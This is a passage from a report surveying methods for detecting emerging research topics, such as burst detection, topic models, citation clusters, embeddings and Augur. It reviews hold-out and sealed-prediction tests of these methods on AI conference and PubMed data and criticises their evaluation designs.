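| 1 | 3 | −2.94 |
| 2 | 3 | −2.94 |
| 3 | 3 | −2.94 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.55 |
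| 5 | 11 | 2.64 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 2 | −3.64 |
| 8 | 2 | −3.64 |

Treating years 4 to 6 as a burst improves the fit by 3.74. This exceeds the burst penalty of ln 8, or 2.08, so those three years count as a burst. A single year with eight papers would not have improved the fit by enough.

However, a forecaster would not yet have all eight years of data. At the end of year 4, the usual rate would be 17 papers in 4,000, and the penalty for starting a burst would be ln 4, or 1.39. A burst in year 4 would improve the fit by only 1.30, so the method would report nothing. At the end of year 5, a burst in that year would improve the fit by 2.04 against a penalty of 1.61, and the method would flag the term. It would move the start of the burst back to year 4 only once it had later data. A study that reports when bursts began may therefore make the method look faster than it would have been in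 use.

Monthly counts would shorten the delay but be noisier. A burst may not involve anything new, since an old term can come back into fashion or an error in the counts can produce a jump. Detecting bursts also doesn't show that the terms go on to grow more often than chance would predict.

### Topic models and citation clusters

The methods described so far count one term at a time, so a topic that goes by several names looks smaller than it is. Topic models instead group papers by their overall vocabulary. The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each paper as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words. The researcher chooses how many topics to look for, and the program finds the topics and mixtures that best account for the words in the papers. For example, LDA might describe a paper as 60 percent a topic in which "agent",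 "tool" and "environment" are common and 40 percent a topic in which "benchmark" and "score" are common.

To find emerging topics, a researcher can divide papers by date, run a topic model on each slice, and compare each slice's topics with those of the slice before. A topic with no close match in the earlier slice may be new. This method can detect a topic before its researchers agree on a name, but only after enough papers share a vocabulary. The model represents each topic as a list of words, and Salatino and colleagues point out that these lists are often hard to match to recognisable research subjects, so someone still has to decide whether a new list is a new topic or a new combination of old ones.

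Citation methods ignore vocabulary and link papers through their references. There are three common kinds of link:

- direct citation, where one paper cites the other;
- co-citation, where later papers cite both;
- bibliographic coupling, where both papers cite the same earlier work.

A program looks for groups of papers with many citation links among them. A new or fast-growing group may be an emerging topic. Bibliographic coupling uses only a paper's own references, so it works from the day of publication, whereas co-citation can't link a paper until other papers cite it. But Ghaemmaghami and colleagues report that when Shibata and colleagues compared both methods with direct citation, direct citation found large, young clusters earliest.

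Waiting for citations can defeat the purpose of detecting topics early. He and Chen describe a large study by Small and colleagues, which measured growth by the size of direct-citation clusters and novelty by how many of their papers also belonged to new co-citation groups. The study produced a good list of emerging topics, but researchers already knew many of them well.

Citations can still help to check whether a term names a real topic. One method that Salatino and colleagues review assumes that papers that use a real topic's name should cite one another more than randomly chosen papers do. A phrase like "recursive self-improvement", which some authors use only to motivate other work, might do badly on this test even while its count rises sharply.

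### Changes in a word's company

Unlike counts and bursts, word embeddings can show when an old word takes on a new meaning, as "harness" did. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program learns it by predicting which words appear nearby, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

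He and Chen trained separate embeddings for each year on titles and abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Each year's training starts from random numbers, so the vectors from different years are not comparable at first. To fix this, He and Chen rotated each year's vectors to match the previous year's as closely as possible, which keeps the similarities within a year unchanged. They then defined a term's novelty as

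novelty = 1 − (highest similarity between this year's vector and its vectors from recent years)

A term's novelty is one minus the highest similarity between its current meaning and its meanings over about the previous seven years, the window that worked best. If those similarities were 0.80, 0.85 and 0.88, the term's novelty would be 0.12, which is about the average in the study's data. Because the score uses the highest similarity, a word that returns to a recent meaning doesn't count as novel.

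In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that a bacterium was involved in peptic ulcers, which most specialists blamed on stress and lifestyle. The novelty of the term "peptic ulcer" was low that year and peaked in 1986, when about a tenth of new articles on the disease cited the 1984 paper. Growth in the number of articles peaked in 1988, so the signal came two years after the paper and two years before the peak in growth. For the H1N1 flu virus, the 2009 pandemic raised novelty and growth in the same year, so novelty gave no advance warning.

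Across about 7,300 biomedical topics between 1996 and 2005, more novel topics tended to grow slightly faster in each of the next ten years. A topic one standard deviation above average in novelty grew about 0.6 percentage points faster the following year, while growth rates had a standard deviation of 22 points. He and Chen's whole model, which also included current growth, age and field, explained 1.7 percent of the variation in the next year's growth and less than 1 percent after that. In two of the three shorter periods they checked, novelty had no significant effect on growth a year ahead. The measure may still help flag terms whose meaning is shifting, but it is close to useless for ranking topics by expected growth.

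*Leap2Trend* (Dridi, Gaber and colleagues, 2019) used embeddings to track pairs of terms that were moving closer together. The researchers trained embeddings on 7,241 papers from NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and chose 20 common two-word phrases, which make 190 pairs. They ranked the pairs by similarity each year, and a jump in the ranking signaled that two lines of work might be merging. Between 2012 and 2013, "neural network" and "machine learning" rose 11 places. They took this as an early sign of deep learning, which they say became an independent topic in 2014. Google searches for the pair went from 86 to 329 on their yearly measure over the next three years.

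Dridi and colleagues scored the method by whether Google searches for a pair rose in the three years after a jump. The best way of training the embeddings was to start from scratch each year on all papers to date. With it, searches rose after more than 63 percent of jumps in every setting and over 80 percent in some. This report calls that percentage precision, but Dridi and colleagues call it accuracy and use "precision" for a measure of correlation. On NIPS papers, the best recall was 58 percent.

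These results probably overstate how well the method works. Dridi and colleagues did not compare the jumps with pairs that had not jumped, and searches for many machine learning phrases were rising in those years, so the base rate may have been high. They also chose the 20 phrases from titles across the whole collection, which includes the years they were predicting. One variant used papers from the year before, the year itself and the year after, so a forecaster couldn't have run it in time. And because the list of phrases was fixed, the method could not detect a new term, as Dridi and colleagues acknowledge.

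A model can also learn from embeddings what past trends looked like. In *Identifying Emergent Research Trends by Key Authors and Phrases* (2018), Jiang, Prasad and colleagues fed phrase embeddings into a recurrent neural network, a model that processes sequences, to give each phrase a trend score. The network detected past trends better than methods based only on citations or on how central a phrase was in the text.

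### How authors write about a term

The sentences around a term also show how an author regards it. An author who writes "we use X to sort the images" treats X as a working tool, while one who writes "X has attracted much attention" mentions it as background. Two studies from 2016 tested whether such differences help predict a topic's future.

*Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features*, by Kathleen McKeown and colleagues, describes a system that takes a technical term and estimates its later impact from recent articles. The system drew on 3.8 million full-text articles and 48 million records with only basic information such as title, authors and references. Features from the full text, including the role of each sentence in the argument, predicted impact better than the basic records did, even though the records covered many more papers. Combining the two worked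 best. Publishers restrict access to the full text of many papers, which limits this method, but less so in machine learning, where most authors post their papers on arXiv.

*Predicting the Rise and Fall of Scientific Topics from Trends in their Rhetorical Framing*, by Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and colleagues, studied topics using only the abstracts of 2.4 million papers from 1991 to 2010. A topic model found the topics, and a classifier labeled whether authors presented each one as a method, a goal, a result, background and so on. Topics presented as methods tended to be in early growth, and those presented as results tended to be in decline. One plausible explanation is that methods have room to spread because other researchers can apply them to their own problems.

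For AI terms, this kind of labelling could separate studies that run an improvement loop from those that mention "recursive self-improvement" only as a distant goal. Chen and colleagues had to make that distinction by reading papers. But the labelling depends on existing papers that discuss the topic in recognisable terms, so it can't help with a topic that has barely any.

### Forecasting a topic before it has a name

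Augur tries to detect emerging topics by looking for the faster collaboration between existing areas that tends to come before a new topic. Salatino (2018) found this pattern in *Early Detection of Research Trends* by comparing the neighbourhoods of topics that were about to appear with those of a control group of established topics.

Augur starts with a list of known topics, the Computer Science Ontology, which an algorithm generated from 16 million publications. The current version has about 14,000 topics. For each of five consecutive years, Augur draws a network in which each topic is a point and a line joins two topics if at least one paper covers both. It records how many papers each topic has and how many each pair shares. Suppose two topics have 100 papers each, and they share 5 in the first year and 20 in the fifth. Researchers are combining them much more often, and if the same is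 happening among several neighbouring topics, a new topic may be forming.

Such groups are hard to find in a dense network. An existing technique, the clique percolation method, looks for sets of topics that are all linked to one another and merges the sets that overlap. On computer science networks it merged far too many, and the largest group for the year 2000 had 1,124 topics. A researcher can break up the groups by filtering out weaker links, which Salatino compares to raising the sea level around a hilly island, separating the hills but submerging the lower ones. Augur's version looks for the peaks instead, so a small group can survive next to a large one. Augur outputs clusters of existing topics, to which it can add active authors and relevant papers.

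To test the method, Salatino and colleagues compiled 1,408 topics that emerged in computer science between 2000 and 2011 and listed the older topics, or "ancestors", related to each. A cluster counted as correct if it matched the ancestors of a topic on the list. For example, a cluster in the 1999 network matched the ancestors of the Resource Description Framework, a standard for describing data on the web that emerged in 2000 according to the list.

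| Network year | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 2000 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 2001 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 2002 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 2003 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 2004 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 2005 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 2006 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 2007 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 2008 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 2009 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The method's best precision was 0.86, in 1999. The four other clustering methods in the comparison did far worse, with recall never above 0.11. One of them reached a precision of 0.96 in 2000 but found only 1 percent of the topics.

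Precision probably fell after 2005 largely because the list of correct answers stopped at 2011. But that doesn't explain why recall also fell, from 0.66 in 2005 to 0.33 in 2008. Augur may have become worse at finding new topics in those years, perhaps because the field was changing in ways that the ontology described poorly.

Even the early scores need some caution, because the ontology came from a collection that included later papers, so the 1999 network may have contained topics that seemed important only in hindsight. A match is also less informative than a written forecast. It indicates that several known areas are converging, but the reader has to work out what they might produce.

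### Earliness, vocabulary and citations

| Method | Earliest signal | Vocabulary needed | Needs citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth ratios | Third year of a term's use | The term must exist | No |
| Burst detection | One or two periods into the rise | The term must exist | No |
| Topic models | When several papers share a vocabulary | No fixed list | No |
| Citation clusters | When papers begin to cite one another | None | Yes |
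| Embeddings | When a term's context shifts | The term must exist and be fairly common | No |
| Full-text and rhetorical features | When several papers discuss the topic | A term or a set of shared words | Optional |
| Augur | Before the topic has a name | A list of existing topics | No |

The delays in the table matter more in machine learning than in the fields where researchers developed most of these methods. "Harness engineering" came into use in February 2026 and had practitioners' guides by April. Liu and Porter's rule that a term must appear in three different years would exclude it until 2028. Burst detection on monthly counts could flag it within a month or two of a sharp rise. He and Chen's embeddings could show that "harness" had begun to appear near "agent" and "model", but their method required a term to occur more than 50 times in a year, which is a lot for a new phrase.

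Augur could in principle have given a warning before February, if work on language models, software tools and testing was already converging. But its five-year networks are better suited to slow convergence than to convergence over a few months. Its list of topics would also have to be up to date. Salatino and colleagues say the ontology is easy to update by rerunning the algorithm on newer papers. A forecaster using Augur on AI would have to do this often and freeze each version before making predictions from it, so that later knowledge did not leak into the test.

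## Do flagged topics go on to grow?

A few researchers have tested whether flagged topics grow by running a *hold-out test* on past data, in which they fix a method using earlier years and score it on later ones. Most of these tests cover biomedicine or science as a whole, but one covers AI specifically.

### Four warning signs at five AI conferences

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 at ACL, ICML, CVPR (computer vision), and ICLR and NeurIPS (both general machine learning). They used a program to extract key phrases from each paper's title and any author-supplied keywords, merged variant wordings into standard labels, and counted the papers under each label every year.

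Counts for some topics rose sharply. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a key phrase containing "language model". There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them, rose from about 128 in 2022 to about 2,101 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban examined five topics that had surged: transformers, diffusion models, large language models, and two ways of representing 3D scenes (neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting). Each surged one to three years after it first appeared in noticeable numbers.

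From these cases they derived four criteria for spotting a topic that is about to surge:

- **Recency:** it first reached three papers in a year within the past three years.
- **Acceleration:** its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- **Spread:** it appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- **Size:** it had between 5 and 300 papers in the year.

The test applied the criteria to the 223 topics that had ten or more papers in 2022, as those topics stood that year, and then checked which ones "exploded". A topic exploded if its count in its best year from 2023 to 2025 was at least three times its 2022 count.

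| | Exploded | Did not explode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met all four criteria | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Did not | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Of the 71 flagged topics, 19 went on to grow, a precision of 27 percent. The base rate was 13.5 percent, or 30 of all 223 topics. The 19 flagged topics that grew were 63 percent of the 30 that did (recall).

This is better than chance. Picking 71 of the topics at random would have caught nine or ten of the 30 that exploded, and would have been very unlikely to catch 19. But the sample is small, so the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at about 18 to 38 percent for precision and about 46 to 78 percent for recall.

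### How much a flag should change a forecast

A *likelihood ratio* measures how much more often a signal appears before an event than when no event follows. Here the criteria flagged 19 of the 30 topics that exploded (63.3 percent) and 52 of the 193 that did not (26.9 percent), so

likelihood ratio = 0.633 / 0.269 = 2.35

To use the ratio, a forecaster converts the base rate into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. The base rate for a topic exploding is 13.5 percent, which is odds of 30 to 193, or 0.155. Multiplying by 2.35 gives odds of 0.365, and 0.365 / 1.365 is 27 percent, the forecast for a flagged topic.

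The criteria did not flag 36.7 percent of the topics that exploded or 73.1 percent of those that did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.50. A topic's chance of exploding therefore falls from 13.5 percent to about 7 percent if it is not flagged, whereas a flag roughly doubles the 13.5 percent chance.

A ratio of this size is little help in predicting rare events. If only 1 percent of topics were going to explode, a flagged topic's chance of exploding would be 2.3 percent.

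### How hard it is to triple

A topic's paper count had to triple for the topic to count as an explosion, but the conferences were themselves growing fast. They accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, which is 2.27 times as many. A topic that kept the same share of papers would have grown 2.27-fold, so a 1.32-fold rise in share was enough to reach the threshold by 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban write that a relative threshold avoids dependence on the field's growth rate, but theirs applies to raw counts, so it does depend on that rate.

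Dividing by 2.27 changes how some of their examples look.

| Topic | Flagged in 2022 | Growth in papers | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline reinforcement learning | Yes | 1.6× | 0.7× |
| Contrastive learning | Yes | 2.1× | 0.9× |
| Federated learning | Yes | 2.5× | 1.1× |
| Causal inference | Yes | 2.5× | 1.1× |
| Interpretability | No | 4.4× | 1.9× |
| Generative models | No | 4.8× | 2.1× |

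The last column gives each topic's share as if the topic had peaked in 2025. A topic that peaked earlier reached a higher share than the table shows, because the conferences were smaller then.

The topics counted as false alarms did not outgrow the conferences. Federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, had 2.5 times as many papers at its peak, but that only just matched the conferences' growth. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell matching examples from mismatched ones, probably fell as a share of conference papers.

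The two missed topics, interpretability (the study of how models arrive at their outputs) and generative models, both roughly doubled their share. They failed the recency criterion because both terms were already in use before 2020.

The same correction affects the contrast between sudden and steady growth. Khanbayov and Kurban present reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, as a topic that compounded smoothly from about 138 papers in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025. That is 8.7-fold growth, but the conferences as a whole grew 8.1-fold, so reinforcement learning's share barely changed, rising from 5.6 to 6.1 percent. Diffusion models grew about 16-fold in three years, which would count as a surge under any reasonable rule.

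If the rule had required a topic's share to triple, a topic would have needed 6.8 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. The stricter rule would lower the base rate. Its effect on precision is harder to predict, but Khanbayov and Kurban have released their yearly counts, so anyone could rerun the test.

The test's criteria were also partly based on later outcomes. The numerical thresholds came only from 2017 to 2021 data, but the idea of what to look for came from the five famous cases. Large language models and diffusion models surged in 2023 to 2025, the years the test was supposed to predict, and Gaussian splatting did not emerge as a topic at CVPR until 2024. This probably inflates the score somewhat, though most of the 223 topics had no part in the design.

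The requirement of ten papers in 2022 also excluded the newest topics. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before answering, grew from one paper in 2023 to 97 in 2025. Flow matching, a way of training generative models, grew from one to 118 over the same period. Both were almost certainly too small in 2022 to be in the test. The recall of 63 percent therefore leaves out the kind of topics that a person watching for new terms would most like to catch.

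Finally, the 223 topics may include singular and plural forms of the same term, so one topic could count as two hits or two false alarms. The ranking of top topics lists "large language model" and "large language models" separately, and "agent" and "agents" both met the criteria in 2025.

### The list for 2026 to 2028

Khanbayov and Kurban also applied the criteria to 2025 data, and 126 topics passed. If precision stayed at 27 percent, about 34 of them would triple by 2028. They singled out several flagged topics for closer attention. The last column of this table shows how many papers each topic would need in a single year to count as an explosion.

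| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Needed by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | None | 47 | 216 | 648 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 13 | 27 | 100 | 300 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 1 | 22 | 97 | 291 |
| Multimodal language models | 0 | 12 | 67 | 201 |
| Language model agents | 1 | 12 | 51 | 153 |
| State space models | 3 | 11 | 42 | 126 |
| World models | 4 | 10 | 40 | 120 |

Their written forecasts don't always match this rule. They expect reasoning to reach perhaps 500 papers a year by 2026 or 2027, only 2.3 times the 2025 count. They expect retrieval-augmented generation to become one of the ten largest topics by 2026, and state space models, an alternative to the transformer, to surge if they prove competitive on long inputs. A reader in 2028 could reach different verdicts depending on which statement they checked.

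The number of papers labeled "reasoning" rose from zero in 2023 to 47 in 2024. AI researchers have studied reasoning for decades, so the rise probably reflects a change in how authors label their work or in the labels the program extracted.

Comparable counts for the 2026 conferences do not seem to be public yet, so the list remains untested. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists "Large Language Models" as the top keyword, with 1,053 papers, but that topic had already surged, so its count doesn't test any of the predictions.

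Conference growth will make the predictions easier to fulfil. ICLR (2026) reported accepting 5,357 papers, up 45 percent from 3,704 in 2025. If all five conferences grew at that rate for three years, a topic with a constant share of papers would triple and count as an explosion.

### Sealed predictions on biomedical topics

A hold-out test always leaves some doubt, because the people who design it know roughly what happened. A *sealed prediction* removes this doubt by fixing and time-stamping a forecast before anyone can know the outcome. Gracia (2026) describes a protocol for sealed predictions and tries it on PubMed in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*.

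The paper has a conflict of interest because Gracia has a stake in Loxyn, a company that sells lists of emerging topics. The paper also has no description of how the company's detector works. The protocol and the scores for public methods are still useful, because neither depends on trusting the detector.

The protocol works as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off date, such as 30 June 2025, and use only what had appeared by then.
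2. Fix the population of candidate topics and draw a list of exactly 20 from it. A longer list could always be stretched until it included a success.
3. Write down the rule that will decide success or failure.
4. Work out how many successes 20 random picks from the same candidates would produce.
5. Compute a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and record it with a public time stamp.
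6. Open the list once the outcome is known, and publish the score whatever it is.

A topic counts as a success if its yearly record count triples and reaches at least 100. The rule compares the year before the cut-off with the third year after it, which means 2021 and 2025 for a list dated June 2022. A topic counts as a failure if its record count falls by 30 percent or more. Any other topic counts as neither.

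Very few topics succeed by this rule. Over four years, the median topic grew by 18 percent, 1.7 percent of topics tripled, and 1.4 percent both tripled and reached 100 records. About 9.4 percent failed. Between the 2017 and 2022 cut-offs, the share of topics that failed rose from 3.6 to 15.8 percent and the share that succeeded halved, so a hit rate from one period may not hold in the next.

The gap between 1.7 percent in PubMed and 13.5 percent at the AI conferences has several causes. The AI conferences more than doubled in size during the test. The AI test also covered only topics that already had ten papers at leading venues, and it used each topic's best year, whereas Gracia counts only the final year.

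Gracia then ran simple public methods on all the topics, with 20 picks a year for six years, or 120 in total.

| Method | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Largest topics last year | 0 | 5 |
| Simple growth ratio | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection | 45 | 10 |

Picking the largest topics found no successes, since a topic that is already huge doesn't triple. Ranking by simple growth found 22 successes, about 12 times as many as expected by chance, but 47 of its picks then shrank by 30 percent or more. Many topics that grow quickly evidently shrink afterward, so a list of the fastest-growing topics will contain more future failures than successes.

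Burst detection did much better, with 45 successes and about as many failures as chance would produce. The other 65 picks neither tripled nor collapsed. This is the best evidence so far that a published, off-the-shelf method can pick out topics that will keep growing. The evidence comes from biomedicine, though, and burst detection has not been tested the same way on AI papers.

Loxyn's own detector scored 85 successes and 3 failures out of 120. Random choice would be expected to produce 1.8 successes, but the detector first narrows the field to a pool of promising candidates, and random picks from that pool would produce 26.7. Gracia treats the pool as the fair comparison and reports an advantage of about three to one. Loxyn also developed the detector on these same years, already knowing the results. One revision did well in validation because it had access to data up to 2025 when it evaluated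 topics from 2021. Without the later data, it performed far worse than the version it was meant to improve.

The paper also estimates how much picking the best method after seeing the scores raises the result. On an earlier version of the benchmark, the combination chosen this way had 88 successes, while the same procedure run without seeing the scores had 82. Few academic tests of topic detection report such an estimate, and the scores of the rest may be too high for the same reason.

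Gracia also compared the detector with eight research funders in Europe and the United States, using the 20 candidate topics named in the most grants each year. Between 21 and 36 percent of these later succeeded, against 22 percent for random picks from the same pool, so the number of grants naming a topic was a weak guide to its growth at best. The comparison may be unfair to funders, since a grant can describe a topic without naming it and funders don't try to maximise the number of papers.

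The real test will come when Gracia judges two lists that Loxyn sealed on 7 October 2026, one in early 2029 and the other in early 2030. Loxyn has sealed six lists of 20 topics, but only these two use exactly the program that scored 85. If the program is as good as its past scores suggest, each list should contain about 14 successes, compared with between four and five for random picks from the pool. The list due in 2029 is a weaker test because Loxyn sealed it 15 months after its cut-off date, when the year's papers were already available to read. Loxyn sealed the other list about three months after its cut-off date.

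Gracia searched public sources in September 2026 and found no commercial provider or government programme that had published an evaluation of its own past lists.

### Growth in research communities

Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, grouped tens of millions of papers into roughly 100,000 research communities by their citation links and tried to predict which communities would grow fastest. They did not use words at either step. Murdick had managed FUSE, and the team adopted that programme's standard of success, which came from weather forecasting.

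The standard is the critical success index:

index = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

A forecaster who predicts major storms three days ahead is right about one time in three and misses about half of the storms. For every hit there are about two false alarms and one miss, so the index, which is hits divided by the total of all three, is about 1 / 4, or 25 percent. By the same measure, Khanbayov and Kurban's criteria scored 19 / 82, or 23 percent, slightly below the storm forecaster.

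Klavans and colleagues defined exceptional growth as a rise of at least 8 percent a year in a community's share of all publications, measured from the community's peak to three years after the forecast. For a community at its peak when they made the forecast, that means a 1.26-fold rise in share over three years, which is close to the 1.32-fold rise that an AI topic needed to "explode" in the other study.

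They predicted growth with a score that adds up four indicators, each measured in standard deviations from the average community:

score = 0.292 · stage + 0.473 · paper youth + 0.100 · change in reference youth + 0.113 · papers in top journals

Stage is 1 / (years since the community's peak + 1), so it equals 1 when a community's share is at its highest ever. Paper youth is higher when more of a community's papers are recent. The third indicator rises when authors start citing newer work than they used to. Stage alone rules out most candidates. Among communities with at least 20 papers in 2013, 18 percent of those at their peak went on to grow exceptionally, compared with only four of the 13,150 that had peaked more than five years earlier.

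The forecasts met the 25 percent standard in six of nine broad fields, including computing. Of 3,261 computing communities in 2014, 172 grew exceptionally over the next three years. The computing forecast had 43 percent precision and 65 percent recall, and eight of its ten top-ranked communities succeeded, including those on software-defined networks and the internet of things. The forecasts did worst in a field that combines political science, law, economics and management, where precision was 20 percent.

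Two features of the design make these results look slightly better than those of a live forecast. Klavans and colleagues set the number of predictions at 1.5 times the number of communities that turned out to grow exceptionally, which a live forecaster would have to estimate. They also fitted the four weights to forecasts from 2013 and 2014, so the computing result comes from a year used to set them. Overfitting should be minor, because they fitted only four weights to more than 160,000 data points.

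Klavans and colleagues also published a list of ten AI communities that they expected to grow exceptionally after 2018. The list included generative adversarial networks, convolutional neural networks, image captioning, few-shot learning and word embeddings. They planned to score it once they had data through 2021, but Gracia looked for the results and did not find them. No label on the list mentions language models or transformers. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since the surge at the AI conferences came after the forecast window closed, but it shows how much a three-year forecast can leave out.

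Boyack and Klavans (2022) released 81 indicators for 20,747 communities in *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"*, along with a record of which communities grew over three and four years from 2016. Other researchers could use these data to check the method.

Likelihood ratios for the various tests cover a huge range.

| Test | Base rate | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
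|---|---|---|---|
| Khanbayov and Kurban, AI topics | 13.5% | 27% | 2.35 |
| Gracia's detector, within its own pool | 22% | 71% | 8.5 |
| Klavans and colleagues, computing communities | 5.3% | 43% | 13.5 |
| Burst detection, all PubMed topics | 1.5% | 37.5% | 39 |

The ratios differ so much partly because the comparison groups do. Most PubMed topics and most research communities are stable, so a method gets a high ratio just by avoiding topics that nobody would expect to surge. Gracia's detector would have a ratio of about 160 if the same list were compared with all PubMed topics instead of the detector's own pool. Choosing among AI terms that are already attracting attention is much harder, and 2.35 is probably the closest guide to how much a flag helps there.

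### Five-year forecasts for 125 topics

While several of these tests measure only whether a topic passes a threshold, Ofer, Kaufman and Linial (2023), in *What's next?*, tried to predict how much each topic would change. They measured the share of PubMed records for each of 125 mostly biomedical topics from 1979 to 2019. Their models then predicted that share five years ahead from its past values, the number of patents, the balance between review articles and original research, and a numerical representation of the topic's name.

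The size of a topic is easy to predict. A baseline that used only the value from five years earlier explained 97 percent of the variation, and the best model explained 99 percent. Large topics such as ultrasound tend to stay large. Percentage change is harder to predict. The baseline explained 0.4 percent of the variation and the best model 45 percent. The best model used the topic's name, and without the name it explained 31 percent.

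On the simpler question of whether a topic's share would rise or fall, the models were right 88 percent of the time. The baseline was 70 percent, because most of the topics were rising. Ofer and colleagues suggest that they may have caused this by choosing topics that are active today and leaving out those that had disappeared. A forecaster who follows new AI terms doesn't have that advantage, since the candidates include all the terms that will soon vanish.

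The topic names may also have given the models some hindsight, because the language model that turned them into numbers had learned from text up to 2018, which includes most of the years being predicted. When Ofer and colleagues tested the models on topics left out of training, the names did not help. In predicting the size of those topics, one model explained 75 percent of the variation with names and 86 percent without them, while a simple linear model explained 92 percent.

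Topics with many reviews relative to original research tended to stagnate or decline, perhaps because people write reviews once a subject has matured. A forecaster could easily check this ratio for a machine learning term, but nobody has yet shown that it is predictive in a field where surveys appear within months of a new method.

Ofer and colleagues also used data up to 2017 to forecast 2022. They correctly predicted that graph neural networks would rise, along with a variety of other topics, including cumin. They expected influenza to decline, but it didn't, probably because of COVID-19. A model that learns from past publications cannot anticipate a pandemic or a surprise product launch that redirects a field.

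### What counts as a success

All of these researchers count a topic as a success when other people later publish more about it. Khanbayov and Kurban use accepted conference papers, Gracia uses PubMed records, and the other two teams use shares of all publications. A hype term can satisfy any of these measures, as Gracia acknowledges. Klavans and colleagues come closest to measuring research direction, since they identify communities by their citations and measure each community's share of all publications. But they don't use vocabulary, so their work doesn't show whether new terms predict a change in direction.

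Gracia also reports a small test with a different outcome, in which drug molecules with a stronger early signal were no more likely to succeed. Of the 125 molecules that could be judged, 109 survived and 16 did not. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a stronger early signal than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.496. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

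With only 16 failures, the true value could lie anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. When Gracia compared molecules from the same company, period and type of chemistry, the figure was 0.413, meaning the failed molecule had the stronger signal more often than the successful one. The early rise in papers showed that researchers were interested in a molecule, but did not help predict whether the drug would work.

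*Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* uses recent growth in a research community as one input for predicting new therapies, an outcome closer to what users of forecasts want to know than growth in paper counts. None of the tests of AI topics used a capability gain as the outcome. A topic that meets Khanbayov and Kurban's criteria has a 27 percent chance of tripling its yearly paper count, but that figure is not the chance that AI systems will improve.

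## Where a new term appears first and what follows

Growth in the number of papers on a subject does not settle the direction claim. Evidence on that claim comes partly from studies of which papers other researchers follow, and partly from comparing sources such as grants, preprints, patents and company reports, which can show where a subject appears first.

### Papers that spread a new meaning

Soni, Bamman and Eisenstein (2022), in *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence*, looked for papers whose vocabulary later papers adopted. They used 36,645 papers published between 1990 and 2019 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology.

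Soni and colleagues first looked for words that had changed meaning. He and Chen's method gave each word one vector a year, which blurs old and new senses together. Soni and colleagues instead used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, because it produces a separate vector for every use of a word, based on the text around it. For each word, they compared the average vector before and after each year and dated the change to the year with the largest gap, after adjusting for how much the vectors varied and how often the word appeared. A second program then labelled each use as having the old or new meaning.

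The method detected 2,910 changes in word use. "Neural" changed in 2009–2011 and "embedding" in 2012–2014. Around 2015, "attention" changed from its everyday meaning to a part of a neural network that weighs how much each piece of the input matters. A forecaster could not have known these dates at the time, because the method needs text from before and after a change to detect it.

The next step was to estimate how much each paper helped to spread the new meanings. Soni and colleagues used a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while:

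expected uses = background rate + sum over earlier uses of (influence of the paper × decay with time)

If the background rate for a new sense is 2 uses a year, and two earlier papers add 6 and 0.5 uses after decay, the model predicts 8.5 uses a year. Each paper has a single influence score for all the changed words it contains, so the program can often distinguish two papers that used "attention" in the same year by the other changing words in each.

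Soni and colleagues then compared a paper's influence in its first two years with its citations in the following three. The top tenth of papers by influence received three times as many later citations as the bottom half. After they controlled for early citations, subject matter and the paper's influence on words that were simply becoming more frequent, the ratio fell to 1.2.

They also ran a forecast for papers published in each year from 2001 to 2014, training only on earlier citations. Early citations alone accounted for about 47 percent of the variation in later citations, and the full model for about 49 percent. Adding the scores for new meanings gave the lowest error in 13 of the 14 years and improved the prediction for 57.8 percent of papers. The gain is consistent but small, and probably slightly overstated, because the list of changed words seems to come from the whole collection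 up to 2019.

Soni and colleagues describe the link as a correlation, because a famous author or a good paper could attract both imitators and citations. They also acknowledge that their method can credit the wrong paper when an idea comes from outside their archive, the ACL Anthology. This is likely with "attention", which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced at ICLR, a conference the Anthology does not cover. The method would instead credit the language researchers who followed them first.

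Papers that spread new meanings later receive somewhat more citations than similar papers, but this does not show that the field shifted its effort toward their subjects.

Borges and Cajueiro (2023), in *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning*, used a measure that comes closer to direction. They described each paper by its mixture of topics and calculated how far it diverged from the papers of the previous 12 months (novelty) and from those of the next 12 months (transience). Then

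resonance = novelty − transience

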